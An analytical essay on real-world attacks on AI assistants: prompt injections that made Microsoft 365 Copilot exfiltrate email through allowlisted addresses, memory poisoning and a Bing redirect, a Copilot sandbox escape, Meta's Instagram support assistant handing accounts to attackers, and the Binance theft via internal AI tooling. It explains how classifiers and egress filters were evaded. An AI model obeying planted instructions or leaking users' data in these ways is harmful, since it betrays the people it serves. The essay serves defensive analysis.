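Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats, calendars and files. It searches these for relevant material and copies it into the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, and anyone who can email the employee can add to that material.

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data through Copilot using only the text of a single email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack, named EchoLeak, could extract anything in Copilot's prompt and required no specific action by the employee.

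Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that had already worked on a dozen products. Unlike those attacks, EchoLeak did not rely on the user clicking a link that carried the data.

Copilot had several defences, unlike most applications that researchers build as test targets. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack evaded a classifier meant to detect injections and a filter that removed links from answers. Both defences look for suspicious text, so an attacker can try to get past them by writing the text differently. Nasr and colleagues used this method to beat most of the filters they tested.

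Microsoft finished patching the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

### An allowlist with test systems on it

Four months after that publication, Johann Rehberger, who had warned about the normalization of deviance, reported another way to get data out of Copilot. He describes it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an account of a 2026 conference talk. This time the attacker controlled a Word document shared with the victim. In the demonstration, the victim opened Copilot beside the document and typed only "hi there". Copilot searched the victim's mailbox for an email about a code, and the email's text arrived on Rehberger's server. The same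 attack could have taken Teams messages or anything else the victim could read.

The data left through a new Copilot feature that displayed a preview of a web page inside the chat. A page can load items such as images and fonts from other addresses, and the requests for them can carry stolen text. Browsers limit this with a content security policy, a list sent with the page of the addresses the page may load items from. For Copilot, this list served as an egress filter inside the user's browser.

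Rehberger found that the list was a poor filter. It depended on which Microsoft site Copilot was running on, so Excel Online and SharePoint Online had different protection. The lists for images were long and mixed production systems with test and pre-release ones. They covered part of a Microsoft hosting service where customers control their own addresses, and a few entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. He concluded that nobody was controlling the lists tightly.

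A test address on a production allowlist is a risk because an attacker who takes over any listed machine can receive data there, and companies usually protect test machines less carefully. Rehberger did not need those entries, because the rule for fonts was even looser and allowed a connection to his own server. The mixed lists are good evidence of careless upkeep, but he did not demonstrate a theft through them.

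He reported the leak on 16 October 2025. Microsoft reproduced it on 12 November and recorded it as fixed on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report. EchoLeak had also taken about four months to fix. Customers could do little to protect themselves before the fixes, because they did not know about the flaws and could not edit Microsoft's allowlists.

In a second demonstration, the document planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory, a feature that carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. When the user later pasted a password or code into an unrelated chat, Copilot sent it to Rehberger's server. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. Memory was on by default. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, changes to memory left no entry in the audit log, so a company would have had trouble finding out when such an attack began.

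Rehberger argues that outside communication is the only part of Willison's trifecta that Microsoft can realistically control, because customers buy Copilot to read private data and messages from other people. He doubts that lists of approved addresses are enough. Google and OpenAI now let an assistant open an address on its own only if a search engine has already indexed it as public. An address newly made up to carry a stolen password would not be in the index. Rehberger has described ways to leak small amounts of data despite the index check, but he thinks it prevents large-scale theft and that Microsoft should adopt it.

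### An approved address that passed the data on

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's search service for businesses. The attacker wrote a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When an employee clicked it, Copilot treated text in the link as a request, searched the employee's mailbox and sent the title of an email to the attacker. Email titles can be worth stealing because many services put login codes in them. The service could also search the employee's calendar and files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive.

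Two safeguards failed. Microsoft sanitized dangerous content in Copilot's answers only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already acted on the content. The content security policy worked as designed, but it allowed the browser to contact Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, which then contacted the attacker's server as part of an ordinary feature. A filter that checks only the first destination cannot prevent this, which is why the earlier table of harms lists egress filtering as having little effect on leaks through an approved address. Claude Cowork's filter had a similar gap because it had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service.

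A model that ignores instructions in documents might not have resisted SearchLeak either, because the attacker's text reached Copilot as if it were the employee's own question. The hostile prompt in the February exercise also arrived as user input, when the Anthropic employee pasted it into Claude Code. The SearchLeak link led to a real Microsoft site, so there was no reason for software that blocks suspicious links to block it.

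Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. Taler advises security teams to check their allowlists for any service that will fetch an address supplied by a user. This check is useful because such a service can pass data to anyone, however trustworthy its owner is. It also makes an allowlist harder to maintain, because whoever approves an address has to know what the service behind it can do, and the service may gain new features later.

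### What the attackers had to find when there was no network

Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how researchers used a malicious document to run their own code in the sandbox where Copilot does calculations. The sandbox had no internet access, and full control of it gave them "absolutely zero real-world impact" until they found a separate flaw in the underlying cloud platform that offered a way out and, from there, a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data.

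In the three other attacks, the attackers' main task was to persuade the model. They then needed a way around a filter or an address that the browser would contact, and Copilot's own display provided the route. Because of isolation, the ChatMate researchers had to find a flaw in a different piece of software, which can't be manipulated through the wording of a prompt. Fewer people have the skills to find such flaws, and the platform's owner can fix each one for every product that runs on the platform. Such flaws still occur, as the sandbox flaw that Smalley reported and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 show.

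The comparison is limited because different people attacked different versions of Copilot, and the ChatMate researchers wanted lasting control of the assistant rather than a single stolen message. It still fits the argument from reach fairly well, because complete control of a component was useless to an attacker while that component could not contact anything.

It also suggests that Microsoft had put its strongest barrier in only one of the places that needed one. The code sandbox was well protected, unsurprisingly, since engineers have long known that running untrusted code is dangerous. But displaying an answer could also send data out, even though it looks harmless. An attacker can steal an email without running code, so even a perfect code sandbox would not have stopped EchoLeak, Rehberger's attack or SearchLeak.

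Four attacks are too few to establish that Copilot became harder to exploit, although an email was enough in early 2025 and later attackers needed a shared document, a click or a flaw in the cloud platform. Copilot was also gaining features, and both the preview and the memory that Rehberger exploited were recent additions. Its access to data changed much less. Microsoft closed the route the data had taken in each case, but a successful attacker could still expect access to most of what one employee could read.

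Microsoft could weaken many such attacks at once by cutting that access, for example by preventing Copilot from searching the mailbox in any session where it has read a stranger's document. But employees often want Copilot to use both, for example to check whether a supplier's new contract matches what the supplier promised by email. This may be why Microsoft has chosen to fix one route at a time.

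### Meta's support assistant

Meta's assistant for Instagram helps people who can't get into their accounts, and it could attach a new email address to an account. Over the last weekend of May 2026, attackers asked it to attach their addresses to other people's accounts, and it did. It then sent one-time codes to the new addresses, and the attackers used the codes to set new passwords. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that they briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member with pro-Iranian images. The attackers also said they had taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

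The attackers controlled only their own side of a support chat and an internet connection that appeared to be near the account's owner. The hackers made the method public in a video, and Meta did not respond to questions about it. However, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue and was securing affected accounts. The takeovers are therefore well established, but the evidence for the exact method and the value of the stolen names comes mostly from the hackers themselves.

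It is hard to say whether this was a prompt injection. It was one if Meta had told the model to check that people owned the accounts they asked about, because the attackers then got it to disregard that instruction. Otherwise, the model did what it was set up to do, and the fault was in the design. In either case, ordinary code has to verify that the person asking owns the account before the application attaches an address.

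None of the attackers needed to leave a sandbox or cross a network boundary. A security blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity reported that nobody had breached Meta's internal database, which is probably true, but people still lost their accounts. The assistant had permission to change email addresses and did so for the wrong people, which made it a confused deputy in much the same sense as Tymshare's compiler.

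The hackers said the attack failed against any account with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The same assistant handled accounts with and without this check, so the check apparently made the difference. This is only the hackers' claim, but they had little reason to understate what they could do, and KrebsOnSecurity also thought that even the weakest form of multi-factor authentication would probably have blocked the attack. A code sent to a phone protects an account only if the assistant cannot also change the phone number.

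Meta had reason to give the assistant this power, because recovering an Instagram account through the older support system could take weeks. Many people who need help have also lost access to the email address on file, so requiring them to confirm a change through it would lock some of them out. Meta could instead have notified the old address and waited a few days before making the change, which would have slowed honest users but given most owners time to object.

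Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, fairly points out that attackers have always tricked human support staff too. But a large support department has many employees, and one of them might have questioned a request to change the email address for the Obama White House account. Meta's assistant responded to everyone in much the same way, so once instructions were circulating on Telegram, strangers could reuse them on one account after another. The earlier calculation about repeated attacks assumed the extreme case, in which the first successful wording keeps working, and Instagram seems to have come close to that for one weekend.

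### The Binance theft

The largest loss, from the theft at Binance on 29 October 2026, has the least certain connection to language models. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, put the loss at about $6.3 billion and said that an attacker might have used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals. It did not mention AI. Binance's longer report of 3 November listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

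*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of that report. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a Binance engineer through a job-hunting site. At the end of a second interview, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. The files contained malware that Binance's security tools did not detect.

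On 20 October the attackers used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, and used the tool to take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. On one of these computers they found a token, a stored credential that let its holder start new containers on the company's systems. On 29 October they logged on to the other computer, used the token to start a container, and ran a script that began moving money out of the wallets.

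The attackers took almost $400 million in the first transactions, according to Greig. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but the attackers took more than nine-tenths of the total after that first batch. Binance had no procedure for revoking their authorizations and had to devise one during the theft. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reports that the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, and Binance has said it is repaying every customer whose funds were stolen. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement.

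Neither these reports nor the Binance statements they quote call the attackers' use of the AI tool a prompt injection. The reports also do not explain what the tool was for. The attackers may have logged in as the engineer and asked the tool to do something it was allowed to do on colleagues' machines. They may have planted text for it to read, which would be a prompt injection, or altered the tool's own software. "Compromised internal AI tooling" could describe any of these, and a defence against prompt injection would help only against planted text.

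Some signs suggest that the tool had too much access. Muncaster reports that Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), the exchange's co-chief executive said on 28 November that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. It will now limit employees to the information their jobs require. The co-chief executive is not reported to have said that the looser permissions helped the thieves. If they did, this would be the clearest known case of a company being harmed by access it had granted in a hurry.

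Even then, $6.3 billion should not be counted as a loss caused by the AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the rest of the attack used established methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. The attackers had been gathering information about the wallet team since June, when one of its members installed a tampered program. Attackers that patient might well have found another way to reach those two computers, though nobody outside the investigation can tell how hard that would have been.

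Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Counting the one that succeeded, it stopped about 98 percent, though this crude figure leaves out any other attacks it missed. The successful attack was so expensive because of what the attackers could reach afterwards and how long they could keep using it.

### Which attacks isolation would have contained

The table shows what each kind of protection could probably have done in these cases. The middle column covers sandboxes, network segmentation and egress filtering. The right-hand column covers checks by ordinary software on whether a person or program may carry out a particular action.

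| Attack | Isolation | Authorization check |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A closed route out would have kept the data in | A check of the employee's own rights would have passed |
| Rehberger's document | A short, strict list of addresses would have blocked his server | The same |
| SearchLeak | Helps only if approved services can't pass data on | Asking the employee to confirm the search might have exposed it |
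| ChatMate | Contained the attack until the researchers found the platform flaw | Could limit what a hijacked session may read |
| Meta's assistant | No effect | Proof of ownership would have prevented the takeovers |
| Binance | Segmentation might have kept the tool away from the wallet team's computers | A narrower token would have limited what the thieves could start |

A conventional authorization check fails in the first two cases, as it did for the personnel manager's agent, because the employee is entitled to read the stolen emails. Limiting Copilot to the access rights of whoever wrote the email or document would have prevented the theft, but it would also have kept Copilot from answering many ordinary questions. For an office assistant, restricting where data can go seems more practical, provided someone maintains the list of allowed destinations.

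The harmful action by Meta's assistant, by contrast, was a change inside Meta's own systems, of a kind the assistant was built to make. Companies building support assistants are more likely to face this problem than a sandbox escape, since few of them run code but many can issue refunds, change addresses or reset passwords.

Binance needed both network segmentation and a more limited token. Segmentation could have prevented one engineer's computer, or a tool the engineer used, from controlling the wallet team's machines. A token that could start only approved containers would have been less useful to a thief who reached those machines anyway. Segal suggests stopping the attack earlier by running strangers' code only in a disposable virtual machine, which he says "costs nothing and removes the entire attack". That would have kept the September assignment off the work computer, but the same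 attackers had already tried a tampered program in June and could have tried something else in November.

Using a separate machine for a job interview's test assignment would be some burden, but a much smaller one than working in a sandbox all day. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, considers developers' laptops among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of their owners' work. Prasakis's respondents similarly complained that sandboxes for coding agents get in the way of work.

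### The attacks that go unreported

These six cases are public because somebody had a reason to publish them. Aim Labs, Varonis and Rubrik sell security products, and a flaw with a memorable name in widely used software is good advertising. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on an AI product, and Rubrik presents ChatMate as the first public example of another kind, while acknowledging closely related work by Varonis. Taler predicts that flaws like SearchLeak will become the backbone of attacks on businesses, which would benefit a company that sells protection against them. These incentives do not make the findings false. Microsoft confirmed and patched the flaws that Aim Labs, Varonis and Rehberger reported, and Rehberger received a bounty for his.

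The larger distortion comes from failed attacks, because a researcher who spends a month on a sandbox and finds no way out rarely publishes the result. If the cloud platform had been sound, ChatMate would probably have remained unknown, and the public would have had one fewer example of isolation delaying an attacker. Published attacks therefore make isolation look weaker than it is, and they can't be used to estimate how often an attempt on Copilot succeeds.

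Real losses stay hidden when victims don't report them. The two thefts became public partly because they were impossible to hide. Anyone could see the defaced Instagram accounts, and cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers, where analysts began tracing the Binance money. A thief can copy private data, such as an email, without removing the original or leaving an obvious trace. The known losses are therefore mostly vandalism and missing money, although the Copilot demonstrations all involved private data.

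The lack of any known Copilot victim is only weak evidence that there were none. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because it runs the service and can examine the records. But Microsoft can report only what those records contain, and changes to Copilot's memory left no entry in the audit log. Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants, so criminals are trying such attacks, though it is not known how many of the emails worked.

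Segal describes another reason for silence among individual employees. To report running a malicious file during a job interview, an employee has to admit to looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this delayed anything at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. An employee who broke company rules by pasting a customer's file into an assistant has a similar reason not to mention that the assistant then behaved strangely.

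Even a company that investigates may not learn that a language model was involved. Binance's first statement mentioned only a laptop. The company did not mention the AI tool until four days later, after an inquiry into what may be the largest financial theft on record. A shop that loses a few hundred customer records through its help desk is unlikely to investigate as thoroughly, and may conclude that somebody guessed a password.
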